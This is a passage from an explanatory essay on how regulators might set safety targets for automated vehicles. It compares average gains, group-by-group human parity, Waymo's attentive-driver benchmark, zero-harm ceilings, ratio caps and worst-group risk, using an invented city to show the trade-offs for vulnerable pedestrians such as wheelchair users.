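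Miller proposes that regulators agree in advance on the sets of conditions and minimum sample sizes, then judge each set on more common events, such as injuries, insurance claims and illegal manoeuvres that hurt nobody. This should work well for some dangers. For example, counting illegal passes exposed Waymo's school-bus fault before a child was hurt. But a car that sees wheelchair users late may break no traffic law until it hits one, so for such groups regulators would also need to run tests or collect records of late or hard braking.

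### An attentive driver as the standard

Scenario tests don't depend on having enough real crashes to study, because engineers can stage as many cases as they like. The tests need a pass mark, and Waymo uses a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Waymo's tests cover situations where someone else does something surprising and the car has to respond.

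The model's response time comes from data on people who were looking at the road when a conflict began:

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,t_{\text{ramp}}$$

Here $t_{\text{ramp}}$ is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and $a$ and $b$ come from the data. Lowering $a$ is much like choosing a driver who reacts faster. Waymo uses a lower $a$ for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, so the standard is stricter where people are more exposed.

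The model also has an advantage that no real driver has, because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. When researchers reconstructed fatal crashes and put the model in the place of the driver who had to respond, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Matching the model is therefore a much higher bar than matching the average driver.

Waymo's car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model, both within each family of scenarios and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, though it can do worse in individual tests. Good results around other vehicles can't offset bad ones around people on foot. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 10%. For a child the threshold is 1.5%, because the injury estimates ignore age and the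 lower part of a vehicle is more likely to strike a child.

This is closer to a group-by-group standard than any rule now in force, but it's incomplete. Kusano and colleagues treat pedestrians as one type of road user, so good results with adults on foot could offset bad ones with wheelchair users. A regulator could fix that by requiring cars to pass separately for each group. The model's reaction time would stay the same whoever was crossing, so if a car detected wheelchair users later than other people, the delay would count against it.

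Waymo adopted the NIEON standard voluntarily, so at least one company considers it reasonable, even though NIEON is the kind of idealised driver Slotkin complains about when he says people judge new technology against an idealised version of themselves. A more serious limitation is that the tests leave out how often each scenario occurs, so they can't produce a crash rate. They also barely assess judgement before a conflict begins. In Santa Monica, for example, Waymo's car compared well with an attentive driver already doing 17 mph, but both could have been going more slowly.

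Darkness raises a different difficulty because the test result depends on how early the model must detect the pedestrian. At 40 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 41 metres to stop. In the night-time experiment described earlier, the average driver noticed a dark-clothed person on the left at about 23 metres. An automated car that detected the person at that distance, with the same reaction time and braking, would hit them at about 35 mph and still meet a human-parity target.

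The remedy is to assume in night-time tests that the driver model sees as well as it would in daylight. If nothing blocks the view from 60 metres away, the model then stops with 19 metres to spare, and the car has to stop too. That is a fair requirement for a machine, since the lidar in Tempe detected a woman in a dark coat at about 100 metres. It might be much harder for a camera-only car to meet, but the manufacturer chose the sensors.

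### A ceiling for everyone

Sweden's Vision Zero policy, adopted in 1997, holds that no death or serious injury on the roads is acceptable, and it makes the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for ensuring that ordinary mistakes don't kill. Taken literally, it sets a ceiling of zero deaths and serious injuries for every group. Conner presents his organisation's long-term goal, a hundredfold improvement on human drivers, as a way to align automated vehicles with Vision Zero. He points out that commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile. Aviation shows what strict regulation can achieve, but airliners don't operate among children on foot.

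A hundredfold average gain would provide most of the protection of a separate ceiling. By the earlier reasoning about average gains, it would keep any group that suffers at least 1% of today's total harm from ending up worse off. Wheelchair users are probably one such group.

None of these proposals sets a number for each group, so a regulator who wanted a less distant ceiling would have to justify one. The table's ceiling of 10 is the risk that human drivers pose to group X, the safest group today, so it would give everybody at least that much protection. This resembles the expert group's aim of giving vulnerable road users the same level of protection as others.

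The main drawback of a ceiling is delay. A ceiling of 10 keeps System 3 off the road, even though that system is safer than human drivers for both groups. The ceiling also gives a company a reason to avoid the most dangerous streets, which leaves the people there with human drivers. Group non-inferiority creates less of this incentive because the human benchmark is also higher on dangerous streets.

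One reply is to lower the ceiling over time. If it started at 30 and fell by 2 a year, System 3 would comply for three years, and its maker would then have to make it safer for group Y. But if the maker failed, banning the system would raise group Y's risk from 24 to 30, because human drivers would replace it. Fines or a freeze on new vehicles would make more sense.

*Safety First, Always*, by Families for Safe Streets, also proposes five stages, from simulation to full commercial service, with regulators deciding when a company can move on. The tenfold gain applies only at the last stage, and Changing Lanes reports example thresholds of two and four times safer for supervised pilots. System 3 is nearly three times safer than human drivers, so it could run a pilot at the twofold threshold. System 4 couldn't, because it is only 1.5 times safer on average, even though it is by far the safest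 of the four for group Y.

One technical argument for a very high average bar is that it simplifies comparison with human drivers. Koopman and Widen note that fair comparisons are complicated, since the type of road alone changes Pennsylvania's death rate per mile by a factor of about five. With a tenfold or greater safety margin, analysts could ignore many of the smaller differences between the human and automated driving being compared. However, such a bar demands more than a system needs to beat human drivers.

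### When equality makes people worse off

A ratio cap limits how much more dangerous the roads can be for one group than for another. The closest proposal is the European expert group's call to reduce large disparities. The group describes this as correcting inequalities that partly come from how people drive now, and denies that it would value a cyclist's safety above anyone else's.

A company can satisfy a ratio cap without helping anybody. To bring System 3 within the limit of 1.25, it could raise group X's risk from 2 to 19.2 and leave group Y's at 24. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection in the 1990s. If equality is good in itself, then harming the better-off is an improvement in at least one respect even when no one gains, which many people find absurd.

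But few supporters of fairness want equality alone. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues for distributing risk fairly as well as minimizing deaths and injuries. Under the European expert group's safeguard, nobody else's risk may rise above today's level. This would rule out the change to System 3, because it would raise group X's risk above the 10 it faces from human drivers.

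But this safeguard doesn't prevent all levelling down. If a system had a risk of 2 for group X and 10 for group Y, its maker could meet the cap by raising group X's risk to 8. Both groups would still be at least as safe as they are with human drivers, but the average risk would rise from 2.8 to 8.2 and group Y would be no safer.

A stricter rule would forbid any software release that makes a group less safe than the previous release did. It would stop that manoeuvre, but it would also stop a company from replacing System 3 with System 4, which cuts group Y's risk by two-thirds but raises group X's somewhat. A better rule might allow one group's risk to rise only if it stays at or below the human level and a group at higher risk becomes safer as a result.

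Regulators could check this when software changes. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK Government advisory body, suggests in *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) that a company should submit a new safety report if changes to its car's priorities might shift risk between classes of road user. The conflict may be rare in practice, since the retraining that Wilson and colleagues did to help dark-skinned people also helped light-skinned people.

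### Putting the group at highest risk first

The target of lowest worst-group risk depends only on the risk to the worst-off group. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Machine-learning researchers use a similar rule when they train a model to minimise its error on whichever group it handles worst. None of the road safety proposals described here adopts this target.

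Unlike a ratio cap, this target gives nobody a reason to harm group X, since doing so never lowers the highest risk. Its weakness is that only the risk to the worst-off group counts. Suppose a fifth system had a risk of 1 for group X and 8.1 for group Y. Its average risk would be 1.71, against 8 for System 4. System 4 would still rank higher under this target, because its highest risk is 8 rather than 8.1. Hardly anyone would accept nearly five times as many deaths for so small a gain to group Y.

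This target is also the most sensitive to errors from small samples. The group with the highest measured risk may rank first only by chance, as may the worst slice found by an automatic search. The target works better as a guide to where engineers should look next than as a condition for putting a car on the road.

### As safe as technology allows

Regulators could instead require the safest performance that technology allows, so that companies have to keep improving after they match human drivers. Koopman and Widen describe versions of this in existing law, including the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" and the American test of unreasonable risk, which depends partly on the state of the art and whether a safer design was available.

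In the invented city, this target would exclude Systems 1 and 2 as soon as System 3 existed, because System 3 is safer than both of them for both groups. It wouldn't rank Systems 3 and 4, because each is safer for a different group. A regulator would also have to know what rival companies' cars can do, so the companies would have to share test results in a common format.

Whether a safety change is practicable depends on its cost, and weighing that cost against total deaths prevented can overlook small groups, just as an average does. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at $13 million, and a new sensor costs $5 million for a whole fleet. If the sensor would prevent half a death among all pedestrians, the benefit is $6.5 million and the company must fit it. If an equally expensive change would help only wheelchair users and prevent 0.02 deaths, the benefit is $260,000 and the company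 can refuse. Yet the second change might reduce each wheelchair user's risk by far more than the sensor reduces anyone's. To protect small groups, the regulator would have to consider how much risk each person faces as well as total deaths.

Miller would go further and require several types of sensor to protect vulnerable road users. Compliance would be easy to check, but lidar detectors have trouble detecting people who aren't moving, so a sensor rule can't replace tests of what the car detects.

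The cheapest technology might be a beacon for pedestrians to wear. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation rejects requiring one, because it thinks the company should be responsible for detecting people. It adds that cars shouldn't ignore such devices if people choose to carry them.

### Who counts as a group?

Every target except the average depends on how pedestrians are divided into groups. Suppose group Y consists of two halves that walk equally far, and System 3's risk is 10 for one half and 38 for the other. The average for group Y is still 24, so the system passes group non-inferiority. If the regulator treats the halves as separate groups, the system fails, because its risk of 38 for the second half exceeds the risk of 30 that human drivers pose to each half.

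The proposals draw these boundaries very differently. The European expert group's minimum requirement lists pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers as examples, so all pedestrians fall into one category. The rule from Families for Safe Streets applies to sets of operating conditions, though Changing Lanes reports that the group's framework also requires equal detection across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices. Koopman and Widen's list is the longest and includes road workers, people with sensory impairments and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing.

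Even a category as specific as "wheelchair users" can be too broad. DREDF's *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs* describes a researcher who tested a model with images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive into her. One test doesn't show how often this happens, but a car could do well with wheelchair users in general and still fail to detect her.

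It makes more sense to fix the list of groups in advance, as in an audit, and then search for problems outside it. If we kept splitting groups, each would eventually contain one person, and no data could show anything about it.

### Combining the targets

A workable standard could have three parts, each relying on the kind of evidence that exists for it:

1. A substantial average gain over human drivers, measured by injury crashes.
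2. No higher risk than from human drivers for any group large enough to measure, such as older people.
3. For smaller groups, staged scenarios in which the car must do at least as well as an attentive driver with daytime vision.

If the average gain had to be at least 25%, the first part would reject System 2, whose average matches that of human drivers. The second part would reject System 1. Systems 3 and 4 would pass both, and any purely numerical rule that accepts every clear improvement will leave the choice between them open.

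The third part should limit how often the car detects people too late, not only compare groups. A detector that misses 40% of adults and 40% of children would meet a requirement for equal detection, and a ratio cap has the same weakness. A better requirement would be that the car detect people in every group in time to stop, in nearly all cases where an attentive driver could.

If regulators required separate proof of safety for every group, most good systems would fail. Suppose a system is safer than human drivers for ten groups, and there is an 80% chance of proving this for each group from its data. The chance of proving it for all ten is only about 11%, assuming the results are independent. But if regulators acted only on proof of harm, they would let most bad systems pass for years. A sensible approach for small groups is to require a pass in the scenario tests before launch, and then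 to investigate even a single serious crash without treating it as proof that the system is unsafe.

Some behaviour should be unacceptable however good a car's average safety record is. Koopman and Widen argue that a human driver who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and that a good average shouldn't excuse a car that runs a red light and kills someone. A rule against negligent driving would protect people in groups that nobody thought to list. It would do less for a pedestrian whom the car never detected, unless courts treated the failure to detect her as negligence.

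### Which choices are moral?

How often a system injures each group, how soon a company could build something safer, and how many people would die during a delay are empirical questions, even where the data are poor. But people who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether to choose System 3 or System 4, so that choice is not an empirical question.

For every 100 million miles walked in the city, replacing System 3 with System 4 would cause 5.4 more deaths in group X and prevent 1.6 in group Y. System 4 is better only if preventing a death in group Y counts for more than about 3.4 times (5.4/1.6) as much as preventing one in group X. Someone who weighs every death equally should therefore choose System 3, while someone who thinks that people already at high risk have a much stronger claim to protection might choose System 4.

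The burden of proof is also partly a moral choice, because it determines who bears the risk while the evidence is uncertain. The size of the required average gain is partly a moral choice too. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation says there is no empirically verifiable answer to "how safe is safe enough?". Researchers can survey what people will tolerate, but the results can't show what people owe to one another. Work that Koopman and Widen cite found that four to five times safer than human drivers might be tolerable, while a hundred times safer would be broadly acceptable.

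It also matters whose opinion counts. The European expert group wants public deliberation that includes every part of society, while DREDF warns that minorities need particular protection when majority opinion defines what is fair. In the invented city, group X does 90% of the walking. If its members are also a large majority of the voters, a simple poll would mostly reflect group X's view of how much group Y's safety should count.
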